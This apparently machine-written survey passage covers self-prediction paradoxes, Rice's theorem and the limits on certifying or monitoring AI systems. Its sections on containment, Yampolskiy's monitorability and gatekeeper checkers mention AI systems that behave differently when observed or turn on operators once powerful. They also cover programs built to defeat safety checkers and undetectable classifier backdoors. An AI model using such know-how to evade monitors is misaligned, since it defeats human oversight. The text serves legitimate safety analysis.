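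Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor could assume its list was complete, happen to be right and then calculate correctly. The box would still falsify the forecast, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Dorst prefers a view of the laws of nature named after David Hume, on which laws summarise everything that happens rather than making it happen. The summary has to cover the false forecast too, so a predictor that had the facts right and calculated correctly must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody is being played on a piano when you have to give your guess by playing a note on the same piano, which changes the melody.

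Dorst grants that this explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, an idea that appears to conflict with some of our best physics. Ismael defended a similar account in 2016 and later gave it up.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that perfect embedded predictors are possible. They compare the paradox to telling someone, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast", and adding that the person will hear this and therefore choose not to have eggs. The combination is incoherent, and we can see why without a theory of physics. Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know what makes it so. The dispute matters little to anyone deciding whether to rely on a forecast, because both sides accept that a predictor cannot be right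 about a working contrarian device that has received its forecast.

### What secrecy does

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) describes a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what a man called Bob will do, as long as he hasn't seen the forecast. Bob is a rebel. If he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do after seeing its forecast. Its 99% record is no evidence of how well it will do on this new task.

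Askell shows that three assumptions cannot all be true: that some process always predicts correctly, that some process always defies the forecast it receives, and that somebody connects the two. In the halting problem, we give up the first assumption. In the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father is conceived, most people conclude that the traveller must fail. Askell finds it implausible that Bob could not defy another party's forecast, so the machine must sometimes be wrong. But Askell doubts that this should worry us much, because the errors arise where the forecast affects the outcome being forecast.

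Newcomb's problem shows why it matters whether the target can see the forecast. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 95% of the time has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

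Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but the predictor can be accurate without contradiction. Its forecast has already determined what is in the box, but you can't see the result until you have chosen, so you have nothing to react to if you want to prove the predictor wrong. You could toss a coin, but Lewis and Richardson note that randomising makes a target only as unpredictable as the source of randomness.

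Now suppose both boxes are transparent. If you see the million, you know the predictor expected you to take one box, and if you see an empty box, you know it expected you to take both. You could respond in four ways.

| Your plan | If you see the million | If you see the empty box | Which forecast would be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Take one | Take one | Only "one" |
| Always take both | Take both | Take both | Only "both" |
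| Conform | Take one | Take both | Either |
| Defy | Take both | Take one | Neither |

A predictor that knows your plan can be right if you follow any of the first three, even though you can see the forecast, but it cannot be right if you plan to defy it. Defiance can be expensive, though, because if the predictor leaves the box empty, you have to take only that box and turn down $1,000 to prove it wrong.

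In another version of the problem, the predictor avoids even this error by forecasting what you would do if you saw the million. It fills the box only if it expects that you would then take one box. It correctly expects that a defiant person would take both, so it leaves the box empty. The defiant person then takes only the empty box, which does not contradict the forecast, because the person never saw the million. Similarly, anyone can correctly state how Ismael's device would respond to each input. The device defeats only a forecast of which light it will actually flash, and only if it receives that forecast as its input.

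### When the target can defeat the forecast

The claim that a system told its forecast can always defeat it is therefore too strong. To defeat a forecast, the target has to learn it in time, be able to act differently and be disposed to do so. Ismael's box and Bob both have that disposition, the box because of its wiring and Bob because of his temperament. Most people defy only some forecasts. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control". If you hear a forecast that you will help a neighbour mend a shed, you may see no reason to change your plans, but you might change them if you found that the forecaster was trying to manipulate you.

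Hiding the forecast removes the paradox, but a predictor can reveal a forecast without announcing it. An insurer that refuses to cover a driver after reading his accident record has shown him what it expects. Newcomb's predictor also acts on its forecast, but the opaque box hides what it did until the choice is over. A predictor can therefore use its forecasts without defeating them if the target can't detect the effects before acting. If the target can work out the forecast from the same data, withholding it is not enough, and the outcome depends on which side can finish its calculation.

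A system that predicts itself can only hide the forecast in this way by keeping it from the part of itself that acts. Ismael argues that this can also be an advantage. No device can correctly answer "Is your answer no?", but any answer it gives to "What are you about to answer?" will be correct. Ismael thinks that making a decision is similar, because you cannot be wrong about what you decided, although you may fail to carry it out. Askell considers the related possibility that Bob can't help accurately forecasting his own action between intending it and doing it. If so, he could never rebel against his own forecasts, although he could still rebel against other people's.

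## The view that no procedure can certify every AI system as safe

A predictor can often avoid the paradox of the last section by keeping its forecast from the target. Secrecy helps much less with the hardest task from the first section, proving before a system runs that it will never take a bad action on any input, because some programs are hard to certify even when their behavior doesn't depend on the verdict. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever take a bad action. Several researchers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

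### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as adding two numbers correctly. If two programs always respond to the same input in the same way, either both have such a property or neither does. Containing the word *delete*, by contrast, is a property of a program's text, and a computer can check it with a simple search. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. According to the theorem, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

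The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a procedure C could determine whether any given program is a correct calculator, meaning that it takes two numbers and returns their sum. For any program A and input *i*, we can write a calculator T that first runs A on *i*, ignores the result, and then adds the user's two numbers. If A halts on *i*, T always eventually gives the right sum. If A runs forever, T never answers, so it is not a correct calculator. Applying C to T would therefore determine whether A halts on *i*. This works for every A and *i*, so C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

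The same proof works for any other non-trivial property that a program which never answers lacks. If such a program has the property, we apply the proof to the property's negation instead.

It is still possible to prove that a particular calculator is correct. For example, a program can add two non-negative whole numbers *a* and *b* by repeatedly adding 1 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* until *b* is 0. Each step leaves *a* + *b* unchanged. The program must stop because *b* falls by 1 each time, and when it stops *b* is 0, so *a* is the sum of the original numbers. This short proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which no amount of testing could do.

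A forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, argues that an agent can't reliably work out from its own source code which decision theory (rule for making choices) it uses, or which one a clone uses. A reply points out that the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so an agent may still be able to prove a good deal about its own specific program.

### A program that does harm only if another program halts

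In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply these ideas to machines far more intelligent than any human. They assume the best case, in which we can define harm precisely, and consider a checker that must determine whether a program R will harm people when given an input D.

The proof then uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out a harmful act. T is isolated from the outside world, so running it does no harm. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. A checker that was right about HaltHarm for every T and I would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable, so no such checker exists.

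Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. This requires a checker that can decide whether any given program would do harm. No such checker is possible, so they conclude that containment is incomputable. They call this "total containment" in the abstract of the journal version, and the result does not rule out less exact control. A system that blocks everything would prevent all harm, and one that blocks all harmful programs and some harmless ones could be both safe and useful.

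The proof is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine must be able to run any program on any input. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly infers how a system will behave from what it can express, claiming that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior".

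The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed this reasoning in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we still have a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Developers likewise need to understand only the programs they choose to build, and they can write those programs to be easier to verify.

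This reply needs a qualification, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. The question about it is undecidable because of the variety of inputs it can receive. If a developer builds a system that runs any code it is given and takes harmful action depending on the result, no procedure can tell, for every input, whether that system will do harm.

CSER's case therefore depends heavily on its further point that developers can build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do for a reason, and a capable machine would presumably do the same. Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricting programs and rejected the idea, arguing that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as input, and a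 programming language that can express any computation. But some programs written in such a language can still be easy to verify, such as the calculator that counts *b* down to 0.

Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state program that halts after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other five-state programs were still unresolved, and they argued that a superintelligent machine must be harder to analyse than these. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. The example now supports both sides. People can resolve particular cases even though the general problem remains undecidable, but resolving them took 35 years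 for programs with only five states.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions how far Rice's theorem extends. Fox develops a separate formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has such a trait, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is moral is not necessarily impossible. Fox still thinks the limits of computation apply to intelligent machines. They are physical devices, Fox argues, and there is no physical evidence that any device can compute something an ordinary computer could not, given enough time and memory. If so, a more intelligent checker couldn't solve the halting problem either.

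### Violations can be confirmed, but safety often cannot

Even when a question is undecidable, we may be able to confirm one of its answers whenever that answer is correct. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but it must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately.

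| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of a program's run can prove that the program performed a forbidden action, but no finite record can prove that it never will, because the action could be the next step. For the rule that every request must eventually be answered, a finite record can prove neither compliance nor violation, because a request that has waited a long time may still get an answer, and later requests may go unanswered.

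A proof about a program's code can sometimes establish that it is safe when a record of its behaviour cannot, but such a proof is not always available. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The program is short and easy to read, and it passed tests of up to a million steps, but those tests are no evidence about what happens later.

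Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given checker can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker never certifies an unsafe program, it can't certify this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays closed. This contrarian device forces a careful checker to leave a safe program uncertified, but can't force it into a false verdict. The program is not much longer than the checker, so such cases are not confined to enormous programs.

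Programs that are hard to check seem to be rare among those that nobody designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps missed none. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine. Random instructions are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write, particularly if it were trying to get past the gatekeeper, so the result mainly shows that undecidability in general doesn't make typical programs hard to check.

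### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that it is impossible to monitor advanced AI systems well enough to predict some of their capabilities before they appear. He uses "monitoring" to include understanding a system and predicting its behaviour in time to intervene. Judging each action as the system proposes it is much less demanding, so a monitor that does only this might still work even if Yampolskiy is right.

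The paper formally defines monitorability as the ability to state, for each input, which advanced capabilities might result, but it proves no theorem from this definition. Monitorability is high if these predictions are accurate and confident. Yampolskiy doesn't specify how accurate they must be, and without a threshold there is no definite level of monitorability to prove impossible.

Most of his arguments are informal. People react far more slowly than computers. Models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers neither intended nor tested for. A system might cooperate until it was powerful enough to turn against its operators, or behave differently because it detected that someone was observing it. For some complex systems, the only way to find out what they will do may be to simulate every step.

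These are good reasons to expect monitoring to be difficult, but they do not show that it is impossible. Human reaction times, for example, do not limit an AI monitor. Yampolskiy says his conclusion holds for AI monitors too, but his general arguments about complexity do not establish this. He grants that people may be able to predict particular capabilities, and recommends keeping full logs and having AI systems monitor one another.

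The proved results in the paper come from other researchers. Yampolskiy cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who found that an observer can't always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will obey a given set of rules. He also cites Goldwasser and colleagues, who studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They showed that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that lets them change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Even someone with full access to the classifier's code has no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

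The backdoor result is in one respect more worrying than Rice's theorem, because it applies to ordinary classifiers that always halt. But it requires a dishonest trainer, and it limits what people can learn by inspecting a model someone else trained. It doesn't rule out a developer monitoring its own models.

### Systems guaranteed to halt

The proofs from the halting problem rely on programs that might run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always halt. A standard neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, since we could in principle run it on every input and check each output.

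A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Because it might never produce that marker, developers impose a maximum length, which guarantees that each call to the model ends. But an agent that calls the model in a loop until a task is finished may still run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

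Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended. Halting only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, and checking may still be infeasible. A prompt of 1,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, has 8,000 bits, so the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 2,400 digits. They mention methods that would check whole regions of inputs together, but they consider it more practical to add a judge function, which checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then never releases a rejected output, whatever the network does. They consider the main difficulty to be writing a judge function that captures what people want.

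Some questions are undecidable even when they concern only finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can determine, for every statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure can represent a computer with a fixed amount of memory together with its surroundings. Exhaustive search can check a statement about any one of these structures, but no general method can certify statements about structures of every size.

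This doesn't refute Melo and colleagues. A developer needs a certificate for the machines that will run the system, or for machines up to some maximum size. Even if the developer wants a guarantee for every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system, just as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out one for a particular calculator.

The time that checking takes is a stronger objection, because no method can avoid it in every case. Suppose a checker must determine whether a program will perform a forbidden action within a limit of *T* steps. Pérez-Acle uses a program like D from the first section, which does the opposite of the checker's verdict. If the checker reaches its verdict before time runs out, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take roughly *T* steps on this one, so in the worst case it is no faster than running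 the program in a sandbox and blocking the action if it occurs. If programs are limited only to *m* bits of memory, checking takes on the order of 2^*m* steps in the worst case. A checker can be much faster if it may decline to give a verdict on hard cases.

### Self-modification and the regress of supervisors

If a system can rewrite its own code, a certificate for the current version may not apply to the next one. Suppose a program displays a greeting and then replaces itself with HaltHarm, with a particular T and I filled in. The current version is harmless by itself, but the next does harm exactly if T halts on I. Therefore, no procedure can determine, for every self-modifying system whose current version is safe, whether its next version will also be safe.

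This is again a limit on general methods. A developer could permit only a short list of modifications, each with a proof that it preserves safety, and the original certificate would then carry over. A developer could also stop the system after each modification and try to certify the new version before letting it run. That would prevent uncertified versions from acting, though some safe versions might never get a certificate. (Löb's theorem raises a separate problem for a system that tries to prove that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy.)

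Using another AI system to do the certifying may seem to lead to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than its target will miss some of what the target can do, so an adequate supervisor of a general AI system must itself be general. Rice's theorem then applies to the supervisor, which needs a supervisor of its own, and the top supervisor remains uncertified however many levels are added.

Rice's theorem alone doesn't imply this regress. The argument also assumes that a supervisor must be able to predict everything its target might do, and proof-carrying code shows that this is not always necessary. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and a fixed checker verifies each step of the proof. The checker can be a small program that always halts, even if finding the proof took a far more capable system. The argument also assumes that nobody can certify the supervisor,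 but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out certifying a particular supervisor. If the concern is that the supervisor might modify itself, the developer can prevent it from doing so.

A narrower version of the regress holds. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every program with *m* bits of memory must have roughly *m* bits of memory itself. Melo and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which establishing a property of one computer requires a much larger computer, and establishing that computer's properties requires a larger one still. But both arguments apply only to checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program of a given size. A checker that rejects any program without a proof can be small, but it will reject some safe programs.

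### When the theorem matters in practice

Pérez-Acle gives three conditions under which the impossibility results apply to a real system. The agent must submit programs in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must be about what the programs do rather than what their text contains. Finally, every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check.

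Engineers already avoid these conditions in several ways. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through a technology called eBPF. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Ethereum, a network for running financial programs, limits the computation in each transaction. A sandbox blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can allow or refuse the other safe programs, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

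A language model can review code quickly, but its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. By Pérez-Acle's theorem, if it always gives a verdict, it must be wrong about some program. The program in the proof makes the reviewer wrong by running it, or an exact copy of it, before the time limit. A program without access to the reviewer or its weights could not do this, though the reviewer could still make ordinary mistakes.

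The theorem would matter most for a deployed system whose safety depended on the outcome of arbitrary computation. For example, an agent might run any script a customer sends and delete the customer's old database when the script finishes. If deleting the database is forbidden, the agent is safe only when the script never halts, and no procedure can determine this for every script. The developer can still prevent the deletion by running the agent under an account that has no permission to delete databases, which protects the database whether or not the script halts.

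## The view that a system can predict itself if its forecasts are probabilities

The predictor that program D defeated failed because it had to answer 0 or 1. Both it and D had D's complete text, so the limits in the earlier sections do not come from a lack of self-knowledge. A probability is harder to contradict than a definite answer, and economists, statisticians and AI researchers have found several ways for a predictor to give correct probabilities even when the target reacts to its forecasts. Each requires that the target react gradually, that the predictor randomise in secret, or that the predictor be an ideal machine that nobody could build. In the hardest cases, the correct forecast also gives almost no information.

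### Programs that run their own code

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can work with their own text. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates his recursion theorem. For any computable procedure *f* that takes the text of one program and returns the text of another, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does.

Suppose *f* takes any text *x* and returns a program that prints *x*. The theorem supplies a program *e* that behaves like the program that prints *e*, so *e* prints its own text. For any other operation, such as counting the characters or running the text for a thousand steps, there is likewise a program that performs it on its own text.

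Whoever constructs such a program builds its text into it, so the program doesn't discover the text by inspecting itself. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* credits the mathematician John von Neumann with distinguishing these two ways of getting a self-description. A system can contain a description of itself supplied from outside and use it to simulate itself, but it generally can't obtain such a description by self-inspection.

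Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, considers a universe made up of a computer and its surroundings. He assumes that a program can calculate how the universe changes and that the computer can run any program. He proves that, for any chosen time, some program makes the computer calculate the complete state of the universe at that time, including the computer's own state. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists and finishes, even though the simulation seems to require an endless regress, in which the simulated universe contains a computer simulating the universe, and so on.

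However, the program always finishes too late for its result to be a forecast. Suppose that by noon the computer had finished calculating the state of the universe at noon. Its memory at noon would then hold a record of both its own contents and its surroundings, so it would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. The computer can therefore work out its state at noon only after noon. One of Wolpert's example programs counts until the chosen time and calculates afterwards, which he grants is a mild form of cheating.

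This argument from length applies only to complete descriptions. A forecast of a single output can be very short. For example, a program that announces that it will print 1, and then prints 1, has predicted itself correctly. The main obstacle for short forecasts is that the target may react to them.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of something that depends on people's reactions, such as a price. Farmers who hear that wheat will be expensive may grow more of it, which brings the price down. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, in which some voters join the expected winner and others rally to the underdog. All three concluded that if the forecaster knows how people will react, and a small change in the forecast produces only a small change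 in the result, at least one forecast will come true even though everyone has heard it. A forecast that stays correct after the target has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

The proof is short for a target that either acts or doesn't. Suppose the target receives a forecast that it will act with probability *q*, and then acts with probability *r*(*q*). The forecast is correct if *r*(*q*) = *q*. The difference *r*(*q*) − *q* is at least 0 when *q* is 0 and at most 0 when *q* is 1. If *r* is continuous, the difference must therefore be 0 at some *q* from 0 to 1.

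For example, suppose a target acts with probability *r*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.6*q* when the forecaster announces probability *q*, so a higher forecast makes it less likely to act. The forecast is correct when *q* = 0.9 − 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5625. A forecaster who can't solve the equation could try announcing a number, seeing how often the target acts, and announcing that frequency instead.

| Forecast | Probability that the target then acts |
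|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.684 |
| 0.684 | 0.4896 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

Each revision in the first three rows cuts the forecast's distance from the fixed point, 0.5625, by 40%, so the forecasts approach it. Revised forecasts don't always approach a fixed point. If *r*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, the fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 will move to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on forever.

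An abrupt contrarian has no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct once he hears it. Askell's rebel Bob acts if he hears that his probability of acting is below one half, and otherwise doesn't. Since his response to any forecast is certain, only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct, but he acts if he hears 0 and doesn't act if he hears 1. Any forecast he hears is therefore wrong by at least one half.

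The requirement of continuity excludes many targets besides rebels. If the forecast fully determines whether the target acts, *r*(*q*) is always 0 or 1, and the only continuous functions with those values are constant. So a deterministic target with a yes-or-no choice must either ignore the forecast or react to it abruptly. Prices and vote shares can meet the requirement because they combine many people's choices, so they can change gradually even if each person reacts abruptly. A single target can react gradually only if its choice is partly random or it is uncertain what the forecast was. For example, if random noise shifts the number Bob hears by up to 0.05 in either direction, a forecast of 0.5 becomes correct, because he will hear a number below one half exactly half the time.

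Continuity also does not guarantee a single fixed point. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and a forecast of *q* leads to a run with probability *r*(*q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all correct. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose 0 over 1, although the choice determines whether the bank survives. A perfect record is therefore not evidence that a forecaster predicted events without causing them.

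### Calibration against an opponent

Statisticians met the same difficulty when they studied how to judge a long series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

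A simple proof, which Philip Dawid published alongside Oakes's paper, uses weather that behaves like Bob. For any forecasting rule, there is a sequence in which it rains on every day when the rule's forecast is below 50% and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. As with D, each rule fails on a sequence built specifically for that rule.

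Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can randomise its forecasts so that it will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, to within any tolerance it chooses in advance, whatever weather an opponent chooses. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

Foster later found a simpler method. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and records whether it has rained too often or too rarely after each one. It can't have rained too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. So unless the record for some percentage is exactly balanced, there must be two neighbouring percentages, perhaps 49% and 50%, with too much rain after the lower forecast and too little after the higher. The forecaster chooses between these two at random. If it rains,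 the record for 49% gets worse and the record for 50% gets better. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The forecaster sets the odds so that the expected gain and loss almost cancel, whichever weather the opponent picks.

Randomising works only if the draw stays hidden until the target has acted. If Bob sees whether today's number is 49 or 50, he can defeat it as easily as before. The forecaster therefore still needs secrecy, but it has to hide only the draw, not its whole method.

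If the draw can't stay hidden, the forecaster can still pass a weaker test. In 2018 Foster and Sergiu Hart showed that a deterministic forecaster can achieve "smooth" calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, even against an opponent who sees each forecast in advance. Against Bob, it could alternate between 49% and 51%. Bob acts whenever he hears 49% and never when he hears 51%, so he acts half the time overall, which matches the average forecast of 50%. (Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, treats statements about its own forecasts in much the same way.) The forecaster passes the test even though anyone who knows Bob's rule could predict exactly what he will do each day.

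Even ordinary calibration can be useless. If it rains every other day, a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but someone who has noticed the pattern can predict every day correctly. Or suppose an AI agent deletes records it should keep in one task out of a thousand. A monitor that assigns a probability of 0.1% to every task is calibrated, but it doesn't help the developer decide which task to stop. Calibration is also a property of a long series of forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee that the forecast for a single important decision will be accurate.

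### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists often study what programs could do with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Wolpert's two devices are in the same position when the first has to match the second's answer and the second has to contradict the first's.

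Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code. If each could predict the other correctly, no pair of choices would be stable, because one player would always do better by switching. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. An oracle for the halting problem of ordinary programs doesn't help, because it can't in general predict a program that uses such an oracle.

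A reflective oracle takes a program *M* and a probability *p*, and says whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. It always answers yes if that probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Like D, the program would make either answer false if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. If the program asks about 70% instead, the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly 70% of the time.

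The reflective oracle can in effect answer 1/2, a forecast that was not allowed for the box with two lights. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy the rule for all programs at once. A program's output can switch when the oracle's answer changes, but its probability of outputting 1 changes continuously with the oracle's probability of answering yes. The oracle's randomness provides the continuity that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had to assume.

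To choose between two actions, an agent can ask the oracle about a program that is more than 50% likely to output 1 exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff. It consults the oracle once and never has to simulate the other players. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time and correctly forecasts a 50% chance that the other will choose heads, which doesn't help either of them win.

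No ordinary program can compute the oracle's probabilities for every question. If one could, a contrarian program could run the same computation to calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes, then react abruptly to that number instead of to a random answer, and there would again be no fixed point. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right probability, but it can never determine that the guesses have settled. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), this is possible for some reflective oracles but not for all.

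A computer can calculate the oracle's probabilities for a finite list of questions if the programs consult the oracle a limited number of times and only about questions on the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a list into a game whose Nash equilibria give those probabilities. For ten questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most three times, the game has 70 players.

All the players must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* considers critical but hard to justify. It matters because many games have several equilibria, and each corresponds to a different oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If one consults the oracle for the equilibrium in which everyone keeps left, and the other consults the oracle for the one in which everyone keeps right, each will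 wrongly predict what the other does and they will collide.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these ideas to describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Standard theories of learning agents treat the agent as separate from its environment. Such an agent has hypotheses about what it will observe after each possible action, but none about which action it will take. In the paper's theory, each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and updates it by Bayes's rule after each of its actions and observations.

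Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's forecasts of its actions and observations almost certainly converge on the true probabilities if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gave the actual universe some probability above zero at the start. The total loss from having to learn is also limited. For example, if the agent gave the actual universe an initial probability of 1/1,024, its total expected loss is at most 10 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the truth from the beginning, however long it goes on predicting.

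The condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its list of hypotheses. If the actual universe is missing from the list and we add it, the agent may behave differently, and the universe we added is then no longer the actual one. With two agents that model each other, each addition to one list can change the other agent's behaviour, which requires another addition, and so on. The list has to be a fixed point, already rich enough to describe agents that reason with the same list.

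AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, does not meet the condition when it shares a world with another AIXI. It considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can carry out AIXI's own reasoning, so a world with a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. A reflective oracle solves this problem because programs that consult it can describe agents that also consult it. Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. It handles programs that run forever better, but it requires all agents to start with the same probabilities and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

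Both solutions show that accurate self-prediction is consistent, but neither gives a method for achieving it. Convergence is also guaranteed only for predictions about what actually happens. An agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never depart from it or find out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, any set of deterministic strategies, however poor, is the best choice under some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. An agent can therefore predict its ordinary conduct perfectly and still be wrong about the results of an action it has never taken.

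### What an agent can infer about its copy

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can learn about other agents that resemble it. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and another agent each independently choose A with probability 90%. In the second, each independently chooses B with probability 90%. Before acting, the agent gives the other agent a 50% chance of choosing A. If it then chooses A, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the chance that the other agent chooses A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The agent's choice doesn't affect the other agent, but it is evidence about which universe they are both in.

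Meulemans and colleagues apply this reasoning to the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player cares only about its own payoff.

| Agent's choice | Payoff if the copy cooperates | Payoff if the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

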